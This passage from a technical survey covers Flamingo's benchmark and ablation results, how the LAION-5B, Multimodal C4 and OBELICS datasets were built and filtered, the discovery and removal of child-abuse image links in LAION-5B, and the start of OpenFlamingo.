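| iVQA (video questions) | 37.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 45.3 | 35.4 | 6,000 |
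| STAR (multiple choice, video) | 41.6 | 41.2 | 39.7 | 42.4 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 46,000 |
| NextQA (causes and order of events) | 26.1 | 28.4 | 26.7 | 30.8 | 33.5 | 25.2 | 38,000 |
| VQAv2 | 57.1 | 60.4 | 56.3 | 63.1 | 67.6 | 80.2 | 444,000 |
| COCO | 99.0 | 106.3 | 84.3 | 103.2 | 113.8 | 143.3 | 500,000 |
| VizWiz (photos by blind users) | 45.5 | 44.0 | 31.6 | 39.6 | 49.8 | 57.2 | 20,000 |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 30.6 | 32.6 | 35.0 | 36.5 | 37.9 | 54.7 | 20,000 |
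| Hateful Memes | 56.3 | 63.5 | 46.4 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 79.1 | 9,000 |

The paper's text puts Flamingo ahead of the fine-tuned systems on six of the 16 tasks, but the caption of its results table gives seven. The scores support six, which are the first six rows above. Flamingo lost on the other five rows and on VATEX, YouCook2, MSRVTTQA and VisDial. The 16th task, RareAct, had no fine-tuned system to compare with.

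Flamingo's six wins are impressive because it used only 32 examples per task, while the fine-tuned models used thousands. But some of the models it beat were weak. On Flickr30K, iVQA, STAR and NextQA, even the 3B Flamingo model beat the fine-tuned record, and on STAR an earlier zero-shot system had already beaten that record with a score of 39.4. Fine-tuned models were still better on every task with more than 46,000 labelled examples.

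DeepMind's announcement, *Tackling multiple tasks with a single visual language model* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), reported that Flamingo beat all previous few-shot methods on the 16 tasks with as few as four examples. This is true but less impressive than it sounds, because six of the tasks had no earlier zero-shot or few-shot result to beat, and most of the earlier results on the other ten came from systems that had received no examples. One exception was *Frozen*, which scored 38.2 on VQAv2 with four examples. Flamingo-3B scored 53.2 with the same number, although its language model is only a fifth the size of the one in *Frozen*. This comparison is the clearest evidence in the results that 64 visual tokens and dedicated cross-attention layers, together with far more training data, were an advance.

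It is harder to tell how much of Flamingo's VQAv2 score comes from the images, because the main results table has no control with the images blacked out. A version of *Frozen* tested that way had reached 33.3 by guessing from the text. The Hateful Memes score is hard to interpret for the same reason, since Alayrac and colleagues put the text of each meme into the prompt. The 80B model scored 70.0, only a point above the 69.0 of the text-only model that Kiela and colleagues had fine-tuned. With no shots it scored 46.4, worse than guessing.

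Scores generally rose with model size and with the number of shots, and the largest model gained most from extra examples. On VQAv2, going from 0 to 32 shots added 11.3 points for the 80B model and 7.9 for the 3B model. But the 3B model peaked at four shots on TextVQA, and the 80B model did better on Flickr30K with 16 shots (78.9) than with 32.

Alayrac and colleagues doubt that the model learns new tasks from its examples. They cite research on text models suggesting that examples mostly identify a task the model already knows, and they note that two examples without images were enough for a decent score. The COCO results are consistent with this. CIDEr rewards conventional wording, and a few dozen captions show the model how COCO's annotators write, so some of the rise from 84.3 to 113.8 may come from matching that style.

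In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned the 80B model. They kept the language model frozen but trained the vision encoder along with the gated blocks and the Resampler, and raised the image size to 480 pixels. The fine-tuned model set new records on five of the nine tasks where 32-shot prompting had not beaten the previous best, including 82.0 on VQAv2 (previously 81.3) and 86.6 on Hateful Memes (previously 84.6). On COCO it scored 138.1, below the 149.6 of a system trained directly on CIDEr.

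### What the ablations measured

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system and measures the damage. Alayrac and colleagues ran theirs on Flamingo-3B with four shots, on validation examples from the five development tasks. They summed up each run in an overall score, which divides each task's score $s_t$ by the best fine-tuned result $b_t$ and averages:

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{100}{5}\sum_{t=1}^{5}\frac{s_t}{b_t}$$

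The baseline, for example, scored 86.5 on COCO, which is 60% of the record of 143.3, and 42.1 on OK-VQA, which is 77% of the record of 54.4. The paper gives the drops in the overall score as percentages, but they are differences in points.

| Version of Flamingo-3B | COCO | OK-VQA | VQAv2 | MSVDQA | VATEX | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 86.5 | 42.1 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 53.4 | 70.7 |
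| Without M3W | 54.1 | 36.5 | 52.7 | 31.4 | 23.5 | 53.4 |
| Without ALIGN and LTIP | 66.3 | 39.2 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 41.6 | 60.9 |
| Without VTP | 84.2 | 43.0 | 53.9 | 34.5 | 46.0 | 67.3 |
| LAION-400M instead of ALIGN and LTIP | 79.5 | 41.4 | 53.5 | 33.9 | 47.6 | 66.4 |
| Round robin instead of accumulation | 76.1 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 33.2 | 40.8 | 62.9 |
| Without gates | 78.4 | 40.5 | 52.9 | 35.9 | 47.5 | 66.5 |
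| Gated blocks at every 4th layer | 82.3 | 42.7 | 55.1 | 34.6 | 50.8 | 68.8 |
| Text attends to all earlier images | 70.0 | 40.9 | 52.0 | 32.1 | 46.8 | 63.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 as vision encoder | 76.5 | 41.6 | 53.4 | 33.2 | 44.5 | 64.9 |
| Language model unfrozen | 81.2 | 33.7 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 53.9 | 62.7 |
| Language model trained from scratch | 74.8 | 31.5 | 45.6 | 26.9 | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Removing M3W lowered the overall score the most, by 17.3 points. Alayrac and colleagues take this as proof that interleaved data is crucial for learning from examples. Nearly three quarters of the drop came from the two captioning tasks, COCO and VATEX, while VQAv2 lost only 3.1 points, which complicates that claim. Without M3W, the model had also never trained on a sequence with more than one image, but it was tested on prompts with five. Every run used four shots, so the ablations cannot show whether a model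 understands images less well or only fails to use its examples.

Training on M3W alone was not sufficient either. It gave a score of 58.0 on COCO, close to the 54.1 from training without M3W. Training on M3W and the other datasets together gave 86.5.

The language model ablations repeat the *Frozen* experiment with a much stronger system. Unfreezing the language model lowered scores by 8.4 points on each of OK-VQA and VQAv2 but did not lower the VATEX score, as one would expect if the model lost knowledge from its text training but kept its ability to describe things. In another run, the team replaced the language model with a frozen one trained on C4, a smaller and less filtered text dataset. This model scored 34.4 on OK-VQA and 62.8 overall, almost the same as the unfrozen model, which supports this explanation.

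The team also tried unfreezing the language model while mixing its original training text back in. That version scored 68.6, 2.1 points below the baseline, so continued training on text prevented forgetting nearly as well as freezing did. The stronger reason to freeze in 2022 was compute, since the mixed run needed four times as many chips. Later work revisited the question and got different results.

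Two ablations replaced DeepMind's components with public ones. Using the LAION-400M image-text pairs lowered the score by 4.3 points, and using OpenAI's CLIP encoder lowered it by 5.8. The CLIP comparison does not isolate one cause, because the two encoders differ in architecture, training data and training resolution (224 pixels for CLIP, 288 for DeepMind's). With both replacements, the model scored 64.9, the same as with CLIP alone. When the team also dropped M3W and VTP, leaving only LAION-400M, the score fell to 54.7, so the missing web pages were the bigger problem for anyone hoping to rebuild Flamingo.

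These runs are good evidence for large effects in a small model but weaker evidence about Flamingo-80B. The 3B model has a gated block at every layer, while the 80B model has one at every seventh, so the 3B model depends far more on its trained parts. The ablation runs also used smaller batches and a shorter schedule of 250,000 updates, so a design that learns slowly would look worse in them than it might after full training.

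Noise also limits these comparisons. The team scored the question-answering tasks on 1,024 questions each, which at 50% accuracy gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. That excludes variation between training runs, and the paper reports only one result per design. A gap of 17 points is probably too large to be noise, but the drop from 70.7 to 68.8 with blocks at every fourth layer could be. That design cut the time per training step from 1.74 to 1.02 seconds, and the team went on to use it in the 9B model.

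The baseline was chosen using these same five tasks, which probably inflates its scores. The 11 held-out tasks give an unbiased estimate of the finished models' performance, but the ablations were not run on them.

### Limitations that DeepMind reported

Flamingo classified ImageNet images less accurately than its own vision encoder. The encoder, paired with its original text encoder, scored 77.9%. Flamingo-80B scored 66.4% with 16 random examples in the prompt, 76.0% with the 16 most similar examples from a pool of 5,000 (a method called RICES), and 77.3% with RICES and averaging over several prompts. The best contrastive model of the time scored 85.7%. Alayrac and colleagues think contrastive models do better because classification is a form of image-text matching, which contrastive training directly optimises.

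The paper also shows that, in conversation, Flamingo sometimes gave an answer that was plausible from the question alone but wrong for the image. Users could deliberately trigger this error by asking a question irrelevant to the image. More often, Flamingo guessed when the image did not contain the answer. Alayrac and colleagues suspect that these errors come from patterns the language model learned, which also help it answer ordinary questions. They also warn that results depend on the order and format of the examples in the prompt, and that text output is poorly suited to some visual tasks, such as drawing a box around an object.

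Their bias test used photographs that *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) had sorted by the gender and skin tone of the people in them. That study found that four captioning systems scored between 1.9 and 3.2 CIDEr points higher on images of lighter-skinned people than on images of darker-skinned people. Alayrac and colleagues compared Flamingo's scores on the same groups and tested whether the differences could be chance:

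| Comparison | Shots | Difference in CIDEr (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female minus male | 0 | +2.9 | 0.52 |
| Female minus male | 32 | +3.0 | 0.54 |
| Darker minus lighter skin | 0 | +9.1 | 0.25 |
| Darker minus lighter skin | 32 | −2.5 | 0.76 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups really scored the same. None of the four p-values is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The team called this encouraging but noted that a larger sample might still reveal a difference.

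That caveat deserves more weight than they gave it. A 9.1-point difference with a p-value of 0.25 implies a standard error of about 8 points, so the skin-tone test could only have detected a gap of about 16 points or more. It would have missed every gap that the 2021 study found. Alayrac and colleagues also seem to have miscopied that study's results. They report that two of its systems, AoANet and Oscar, scored 0.0019 and 0.0030 higher on darker skin, where 0.01 is one point. The study itself reported scores 1.9 and 3.0 points higher on lighter skin, so both the sign and the size look wrong.

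To check for toxicity, the team ran Flamingo's captions for COCO test images through Perspective API, Google's automatic toxicity classifier. They read the captions it flagged and found none that were clearly toxic. COCO's everyday photographs made this an easy test, and Alayrac and colleagues say that explicit images or toxic prompts might well produce toxic output. Their model card, a standard summary of a model's uses and risks, limits Flamingo to research and states that the training data contains racist and sexist material and probably personal information.

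### What DeepMind did not release

DeepMind did not release weights for any of the three Flamingo sizes, so the frozen Chinchilla models and the vision encoder inside them also stayed private. It released no training code. According to the datasheets for M3W, LTIP and VTP, DeepMind will not distribute the data to third parties, and the software used to clean it is not available. The ALIGN dataset was also closed. *OpenFlamingo* (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023) lists hyperparameters among the details that developers of such models kept private, but the Flamingo paper gives many of them, including the loss weights, the learning rate and the layer spacing. It also contains pseudo-code for the Resampler and the gated blocks.

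In their announcement, Alayrac and colleagues urged people to evaluate the ethical risks before deploying such systems. Nobody outside DeepMind could evaluate those risks in Flamingo or repeat the tests above.

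## 2022 to 2024: the open datasets and what inspection found in them

Rebuilding Flamingo required public replacements for image-text pairs like those in ALIGN and LTIP, and for interleaved web pages like those in M3W. By the summer of 2023, researchers had published one very large set of pairs, LAION-5B, and two large sets of pages, Multimodal C4 and OBELICS. All three start from Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived the web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. The datasets differ mainly in how their makers matched text to images.

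### LAION-2B: pairs that CLIP approves

LAION-5B contains 5.85 billion image-text pairs. Its English part, LAION-2B, has 2.32 billion, somewhat more than the 1.8 billion in ALIGN. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) searched Common Crawl's records for images with alt-text, used software to detect the language of each text, and downloaded the images with about 300 small cloud machines. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data.

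CLIP then served as the main filter for about 50 billion candidates. An English pair stayed in the dataset only if CLIP's vectors for the picture and the alt-text had a cosine similarity of at least 0.28.

The filter should keep a photograph of a running shoe with the alt-text "red running shoe" and reject the same photograph with the alt-text "IMG_2041". For languages other than English, the team used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26. The filter removed around 90% of the candidates.

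Filtering image-text pairs by CLIP score avoids the cost of human labelling, but if CLIP does not recognise an object, even a perfect caption for it scores low and the pair is removed. Schuhmann and colleagues used a small CLIP model because OpenAI had not yet released the larger ones, and they expected a larger one to let through fewer bad pairs. They also warned that alt-text can be a list of keywords for search engines.

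LAION's researchers tested the data by training their own CLIP models on it and comparing them with OpenAI's. With 400 million LAION pairs, the same number OpenAI had used, a ViT-L/14 model classified 72.8% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 75.6% for OpenAI's. With LAION-2B, the score was 75.2%. The open data nearly matched OpenAI's private data at this model size, but only with almost six times as many pairs.

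Schuhmann and colleagues tried to filter out illegal images but deliberately kept offensive and pornographic ones so that other researchers could study how to curate such data. A classifier scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be "not safe for work" (NSFW), and users can set their own cutoff. The classifier flagged 3% of the images. The team strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research. The download contains web addresses, captions and scores, and users must download the images themselves.

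### Multimodal C4: putting pictures back into old text

Zhu, Hessel and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal C4*, built the first large public set of interleaved documents. They started from C4, a cleaned collection of English web text from April 2019 that many language models have trained on. To add images, they went back to the original pages in Common Crawl, extracted the image links and downloaded the images that were still available in the second half of 2022. This gave them 1.37 billion images for 115 million documents.

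They then removed images with a side shorter than 150 pixels, which are often icons, and images whose longer side was more than twice the shorter, which are often banner ads. They also removed near-duplicates within a document and any image that an NSFW classifier gave a probability above 0.1. The classifier removed about 10% of the remaining images.

It was less clear where in the text each picture should go. C4's cleaning had already removed parts of the text, so a picture's place in the page's source code no longer pointed reliably to a sentence. Zhu and colleagues ignored the original positions and used CLIP to compare every image on a page with every sentence. They discarded images that did not reach a similarity of 0.15 with any sentence. For the rest, they looked for the assignment $a$ of images to sentences with the highest total similarity, under the condition that no two images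 share a sentence:

$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{i} s_{i,a(i)} \qquad \text{with } a(i)\neq a(k) \text{ whenever } i\neq k$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the similarity of image $i$ and sentence $j$. Suppose that a page about baking has three sentences and three photographs, with these similarities:

| | "Knead the dough for ten minutes." | "Bake until the crust is brown." | "Let the loaf cool on a rack." |
|---|---|---|---|
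| Photo A: hands in dough | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Photo B: brown loaf on a rack | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Photo C: loaf in the oven | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

If every photo went to its most similar sentence, B and C would both go to the second sentence, and the third would have no picture. If B took the second sentence because it scores highest there of the three photos, C would have to take the third, for a total of 0.26 + 0.30 + 0.19 = 0.75. The best of the six possible arrangements puts A first, C second and B third, which totals 0.26 + 0.28 + 0.27 = 0.81. B's score is 0.03 lower than before, but C's is 0.09 higher. A fourth picture, such as a site mascot with a best score of 0.11, would have been removed before the matching.

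When a page has more images than sentences, each leftover image goes to the sentence it most resembles. On real pages, matching raised the share of sentences with an image from 22% to 34% compared with sending each image to its best sentence, and it slightly lowered the average similarity, from 24.5 to 24.0 out of 100.

Zhu and colleagues wanted their dataset to cover more than literal description, which is only one of the ways pictures relate to text on the web. Their method works against that aim because CLIP was trained on captions and gives high scores to sentences that read like them. If a photograph illustrates a joke or contradicts the text next to it, the method will probably move it to a more literal sentence or drop it.

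### OBELICS: keeping the order of the page

*OBELICS* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023), from a team led by Hugging Face, instead kept each picture where the page's author had put it. The team could do this because they started from the pages' HTML rather than from text that somebody else had cleaned.

HTML describes a page as a tree. The body of the page branches into blocks, which contain paragraphs, images and smaller blocks. Reading the branches in order gives the text and images in their source order. The team inspected examples of every kind of HTML tag and wrote rules for each. They kept tags that define structure, such as paragraphs and headings, and tags for images and other media. They removed tags that only change the style, such as italics, but kept the words inside. They deleted page headers, footers and menus, which shrank the files to less than a tenth of their original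 size.

The team's rules deleted list items because these are often navigation links, and tables because they are hard to turn into running text. A recipe page that gives its ingredients as a list would therefore lose them.

The table follows the documents through the whole process.

| Stage | Documents left | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Text from 25 Common Crawl snapshots, February 2020 to early 2023 | 41.2 billion | |
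| After filters for English, duplicates and text quality | 1.1 billion | 3.6 billion links, of which 55% could be downloaded |
| After filters on single images, paragraphs and documents | 365 million | 1.4 billion |
| After removing opt-outs, pornography and further duplicates | 141 million | 353 million |

The team removed most documents before looking at any images. A language classifier filtered out 63.6% of the documents as non-English, which left about 15 billion. The team then removed near-copies by comparing hashes of short word sequences. They also trained a simple classifier to tell curated text, such as Wikipedia, from random web text, and kept only the pages that looked more like curated text. These two steps removed more than 90% of the English documents.

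In the next stage, the team kept only paragraphs that had at least four words and in which at least 30% of the words were common ones such as "the" and "of", which spam and machine-made text often lack. They dropped paragraphs in which more than 1% of the words were on a list of sexual or otherwise inappropriate terms. They also removed documents with no images and those with more than 30, whose images are often unrelated to each other.

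The last stage mostly removed repeated content. The team deleted images that appeared more than ten times across the dataset, since these were usually advertisements or icons. When several documents had exactly the same set of images, as copied news stories do, the team kept only the most recent one. Paragraphs that occurred three or more times on the same site, such as "Share on Facebook", made up about 15% of the text, and the team deleted them.

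About one document in 290 remained after filtering, although the starting figure includes pages that Common Crawl had saved several times. Laurençon and colleagues found that stricter cutoffs made the dataset smaller but no better. They advise anyone who wants a smaller set to take a random sample.

### Size, duplicates and length

| Dataset | Documents | Images | Text tokens | Tokens per document | Images per document |
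|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3W (closed) | 43.3 million | 185 million | not given | | 4.3 |
| Multimodal C4 | 101.2 million | 571 million | 43 billion | 425 | 5.6 |
| Multimodal C4, fewer faces | 77.7 million | 375 million | 33 billion | 425 | 4.8 |
| Multimodal C4, core | 7.3 million | 29.9 million | 2.4 billion | 330 | 4.1 |
| OBELICS | 141 million | 353 million | 115 billion | 815 | 2.5 |

The counts for Multimodal C4 depend on the version. The table uses the later counts from Zhu and colleagues, while Laurençon and colleagues quote earlier ones of 585 million images and 103 million documents. The core version is a stricter selection for developers who wanted to start with a smaller dataset. Its documents have 2 to 15 images, and at least three quarters of those images have a similarity above 0.25 with their sentence.

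Multimodal C4 and OBELICS both have more documents and images than M3W, but Laurençon and colleagues found that only 60.6% of the images in Multimodal C4 are unique, compared with 84.3% in OBELICS. They also found that images with many copies were often spam or generic pictures. Zhu and colleagues had removed copies from Multimodal C4 mainly within single documents, so the same advertisement could remain on thousands of pages.

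It is unclear which version of Multimodal C4 the 60.6% figure for unique images describes. In their text, Laurençon and colleagues apply it to the dataset in general, but their table gives it only for the version with fewer faces. If it describes that smaller version, 60.6% is about 233 million unique images, fewer than the 298 million in OBELICS. If the full version has the same rate, it has about 355 million, more than OBELICS.

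OBELICS has more text per image than Multimodal C4, about 325 tokens against 75. But its median document has one image, compared with two in Multimodal C4. Since the team removed documents without images, at least half of the documents in OBELICS must have exactly one. Those documents can't teach a model to relate several images to each other, which was one of the reasons for wanting interleaved data.

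Laurençon and colleagues also argue that the text in OBELICS is better written, because its perplexity is much lower than that of C4 and Multimodal C4. They measured perplexity as how poorly a simple language model trained on Wikipedia predicts a text. They had already used the same kind of model to remove high-perplexity paragraphs and documents from OBELICS, so some of its advantage comes from filtering on the measure used for the comparison.

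### What the builders found in their own data

Both teams checked samples of their documents by hand. Zhu and colleagues looked at 200 documents with 836 images and judged 87.7% of the images relevant to the document and 80.4% well matched to the sentence CLIP had assigned them. Advertisements made up 3.2% of the images and logos 3.9%.

Laurençon and colleagues checked 250 documents. In 90% of them, every image clearly related to the text. In 7%, they found something their filters should have caught, such as advertising or text in another language. In 5%, images showed slides, tables or scanned pages, which can help a model learn to read. The team found no pornographic images and no obvious private information, apart from text about public figures and people in the news.

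A clean sample of 250 is weak evidence about rare content. If a random sample of $n$ items contains no examples of some kind of content, its true share could still be as high as about $3/n$ at the 95% confidence level. For 250 documents, that is 1.2%, or 1.7 million documents in OBELICS. Zhu and colleagues found no NSFW images in a larger sample of 3,700, but their full dataset could still contain up to about 460,000.

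In the model card for *IDEFICS*, its open version of Flamingo, Hugging Face states that the training data includes a small proportion of pornographic content and reports of violent shootings, and that this material is prevalent in the OBELICS portion. The company warns that the model can therefore produce similar text.

One likely reason is how the team set its pornography filter. It found that the classifier often mistook ordinary portraits of women, but not of men, for pornography, and that it misjudged people of colour more often. A strict limit would have removed many harmless pictures of these groups, so the team chose a limit that kept such mistakes as rare as possible but let more real pornography through. The filter removed about 1% of the documents.

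The open data also let the teams count where the text came from. In OBELICS the largest source is the *Daily Mail*, with 434,498 documents, nearly three times as many as English Wikipedia. The ten largest sources also include *Sputnik*, a Russian state news outlet, and *The Epoch Times*. Even the *Daily Mail* makes up only 0.3% of the total. Nobody outside DeepMind can draw up such a list for M3W.

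### Faces and opt-outs

Most people in web photographs never agreed to appear in a training set. Zhu and colleagues found recognisable faces in 28.3% of the images they checked, and they made a version of their dataset with fewer faces. Running a precise face detector on every image would have taken too much computation, so they ran one on a sample of 60,000 images and trained a much faster classifier to predict its results from CLIP's image features. They set the classifier to catch 95% of the images in which the detector had found a face. Removing every image the classifier flagged left 65% of the total.

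Zhu and colleagues checked 912 of the remaining images and found 23 that still showed a mostly unobscured face. In 12 of these the face was tiny or blurred, and in six the person could plausibly be identified. They call this rate low, which is fair for any one image, but at six in 912, a set of 375 million would contain roughly 2.5 million images with a plausibly identifiable person.

Laurençon and colleagues left faces in OBELICS, where they appear in 46% of the documents checked, and focused on consent instead. They considered it infeasible to ask every website owner for permission, so they used a service from the company Spawning to find and remove images whose creators had opted out of AI training. This removed only 0.047% of the images.

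The *OBELICS* team removed images with an opt-out but, as Hugging Face acknowledged on the dataset's page, mistakenly kept documents whose web address had an opt-out. They published a corrected version in July 2023. The page lists 141 million documents in the original and 135 million in the corrected version, so the error affected about 4% of the dataset. The original remained the default download.

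An opt-out register can only protect people who know it exists, so the small number of removals does not show that few people object. The corrected version reflects the register as it stood in July 2023, and opting out later does not affect copies that others have already downloaded.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported the most serious finding, that LAION-5B contained links to many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel was an outside researcher, the chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied the misuse of online technology.

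Looking for such images is illegal for most people, which is partly why the problem had remained a rumour. Thiel described the team's workaround in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Instead of looking at the images, they sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a fingerprint of an image and compares it with those of known abuse images. The service accepted about five links a second, so checking the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years. The team therefore began with the links that LAION's own scores marked as most likely to be unsafe.

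The team sent matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view such material and could rule out false alarms. It then searched LAION's image vectors for links related to the confirmed matches and checked those too. To find abuse images not yet on any list, the team used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn. The researchers reported the links to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada so that the images could be taken down, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

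LAION's dataset contained 3,226 suspected child sexual abuse images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. Public chats from 2021 show LAION's leaders discussing the risk. Its filters relied on a classifier and a list of keywords. Thiel told Hendrix that a child-safety organisation could have helped LAION remove every known abuse image while it was assembling the dataset.

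LAION (2023) withdrew its datasets on 19 December, the day before the report's official publication date. It later complained that it had heard about the findings from journalists only one day before the release, although the Stanford team had known for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn an organisation first so that it can fix a problem before it becomes public, and LAION argued that the Stanford team should have done the same.

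Thousands of people had the old dataset, so if LAION had deleted only the links to illegal images, anyone could have compared the two versions to get a list of those images. LAION (2024) therefore hid these deletions among a far larger number of harmless ones in Re-LAION-5B, released on 30 August 2024. The first version leaves out about 65 million pairs that combine a high unsafe score with suspicious keywords. The second leaves out about 176 million, which also removes most of the pornography. LAION gives the size of the cleaned dataset as 5.5 billion pairs, somewhat fewer than those removals alone would leave. Researchers have to give their affiliation to get access.

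To find the illegal links, LAION compared its data with more than 16 million hashes from the Canadian centre and from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks abuse images. It did not have to open any links because it had computed a hash of every image in early 2023 to detect whether somebody had swapped the picture behind a link. With hashes from Thiel included, the search found 2,236 links. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because the pictures might reveal private information about children.

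Thiel and LAION disagree about the size of the problem. Thiel told Hendrix that the real number might be two to five times what the team had found, but called this a gut feeling. LAION called 2,236 a strict upper bound and said it refuted such extrapolations. But it is an upper bound only on known images that match a hash exactly. The hashes LAION used change completely if someone resizes an image or saves it again, and no list contains images that the authorities have never seen. Of 3,114 hashes that Thiel supplied, only 1,714 matched, which may mean that exact matching misses some copies. LAION is right that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by then.

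Of those 1,714 matches, 788 were in LAION-2B, the English part. The open replications of Flamingo took image-text pairs from LAION, so some of these images may have been in their training data. The interleaved datasets OBELICS and Multimodal C4 may have the same problem. Their papers describe classifiers and keyword filters, but no check against lists of known abuse images. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the Stanford team had scanned only LAION's dataset and that other public datasets could contain such images too.

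Cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. After the new release, ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that Thiel praised LAION's improvements but wanted companies to withdraw image generators trained on the old data.

### Links that stop working

Dead links made it harder to measure the problem. About 30% of the links that Thiel's team checked no longer worked, so some abuse images may have been available when developers trained on LAION-5B but gone by the time anyone looked for them. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) found about 10% of LAION-5B's links dead. The two figures can't be used to estimate how quickly links die, because Thiel's team checked the links most likely to lead to illegal or pornographic images, which websites probably take down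 faster. Laurençon and colleagues could download only 55% of the 3.6 billion images they wanted, from pages that Common Crawl had saved up to three years earlier.

Links in LAION-2B can stop working or lead to new pictures, so two groups that download the dataset a year apart train on different data, and neither can reproduce the other's run exactly. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) argues for storing the images themselves, partly because access to the sources is shrinking. Flickr has restricted access to its openly licensed photographs, and many websites have told crawlers to stay away. The paper cites an estimate that up to 45% of previously accessible content in major datasets became restricted between August 2023 and January 2024. It also notes that every new download of a link-only dataset costs the original websites money, and that many of these websites belong to public institutions.

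Storing copies is easiest for images in the public domain. For a general web dataset it raises copyright problems, which Thiel gave as one reason LAION distributes only links. Storing copies would also have made LAION the host of the abuse images. Links leave the legal responsibility with the websites and with each person who downloads the images, but nobody can fully inspect or rebuild the dataset later.

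### Larger sets, and where the first ones stand

Two much larger interleaved datasets followed in 2024. MINT-1T has about one trillion text tokens, nearly nine times as many as OBELICS, and includes PDF documents and scientific papers as well as web pages. *OmniCorpus*, by Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a dataset on the scale of ten billion images, more than twenty times the number in OBELICS.

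In 2025, both the original and the corrected version of OBELICS were still available under a licence that allows commercial use. Hugging Face's *OBELICS* file history shows that nobody had updated the description for almost two years, and the corrected version still reflected the opt-outs of July 2023. LAION replaced LAION-5B with Re-LAION-5B and urged everyone with an old copy to switch. Re-LAION-5B added no new links, so its newest pictures date from 2022. By August 2026, LAION's *News & releases* page featured large open datasets of audio and of video, including one with 13 million hours of footage.

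## 2023: OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS

The two open versions of Flamingo appeared in 2023. Researchers at the University of Washington, Stanford, LAION and several other institutions released OpenFlamingo, and Hugging Face released IDEFICS. Both teams copied the published architecture and found substitutes for DeepMind's language model, vision encoder and training data. Neither team trained on video.

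### OpenFlamingo's five models

Awadalla and Gao (2023) released the first OpenFlamingo model, with 9 billion parameters, in *Announcing OpenFlamingo* on 28 March 2023, eleven months after Flamingo. It combined Meta's LLaMA-7B language model with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 vision encoder. The team trained the new layers on only 5 million sequences from an early version of Multimodal C4 and 10 million image-text pairs from LAION-2B. With 32 shots, the model scored 84.5 on COCO, against 106.3 for Flamingo-9B, and 50.3 on VQAv2, against 60.4. The comparison is rough because the OpenFlamingo scores come from validation images and the Flamingo scores from test images.

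Three months later, in *OpenFlamingo v2*, Awadalla and Gao (2023) retired that model and released five new ones. LLaMA's licence restricted its use, so the new models contain language models with less restrictive licences, MosaicML's MPT and Together's RedPajama. Gao and colleagues described all five in an August technical report.

| Model | Frozen language model | Gated blocks | Vectors for the two marker tokens |
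|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | MPT-1B | before every layer | trained |
| OpenFlamingo-3B (Instruct) | MPT-1B, instruction-tuned | before every layer | trained |
| OpenFlamingo-4B | RedPajama-3B | before every 2nd layer | random, frozen |
| OpenFlamingo-4B (Instruct) | RedPajama-3B, instruction-tuned | before every 2nd layer | random, frozen |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | MPT-7B | before every 4th layer | trained |

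An instruction-tuned language model has been trained further on written instructions and good responses to them. That training used only text, and the OpenFlamingo team did no instruction tuning with images.

The team trained each model on 60 million interleaved sequences and 120 million pairs from LAION-2B, using 64 GPUs that Stability AI provided. This was twelve times as much data as in March, and the pairs were about 5% of LAION-2B. The team copied Flamingo's loss weights, 1 for interleaved sequences and 0.2 for pairs, and its method of summing the gradients from all sources before each update.

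Zhu and colleagues had kept images in Multimodal C4 with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.15 to some sentence. Gao and colleagues first raised this threshold to 0.24 and discarded the roughly 43% of documents that lost all their images. A threshold of 0.32 would have matched images to text more closely, but it would have removed 89% of the documents and left 58% of the remaining sequences with a single image, compared with 38% at 0.24. The team wanted sequences with several images so that the model could learn to use worked examples, and it also discarded half of the single-image sequences at random. Even so, the median training sequence had two images, while the tests used prompts with up to 33.

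The team also experimented with synthetic data for the 4B models. It asked ChatGPT to write short sequences of sentences and image descriptions, then searched LAION-5B for a picture matching each description. Only about 240,000 of the 60 million sequences were synthetic, so they probably had little effect on the scores.

### Text that does not need its pictures

During training, the loss on Multimodal C4 barely fell after an early improvement, unlike the loss on LAION-2B pairs. Gao and colleagues suspect this is because Multimodal C4 has long paragraphs between images, and a language model can predict most of their words without the picture.

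This is plausible because the loss is an average over tokens. The median Multimodal C4 sequence has 256 tokens. If 20 of them depend on an image, such as the words that name an animal in a photograph, perfect use of the image would improve only 8% of the terms in the average. The other 92% measure how well the frozen language model predicts ordinary web text, which the new layers can do little to improve. In LAION-2B, the median caption has 17 tokens and describes the picture, so most of the terms depend on the image.

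Interleaved data therefore gives the new layers a weak training signal, even if the data is good. The team did not test this idea, for instance by counting only the tokens that an image makes easier to predict. VQAv2 results also levelled off early in training while COCO scores kept rising, which fits a model that keeps learning to write captions but learns little more about answering questions.

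### How close OpenFlamingo came

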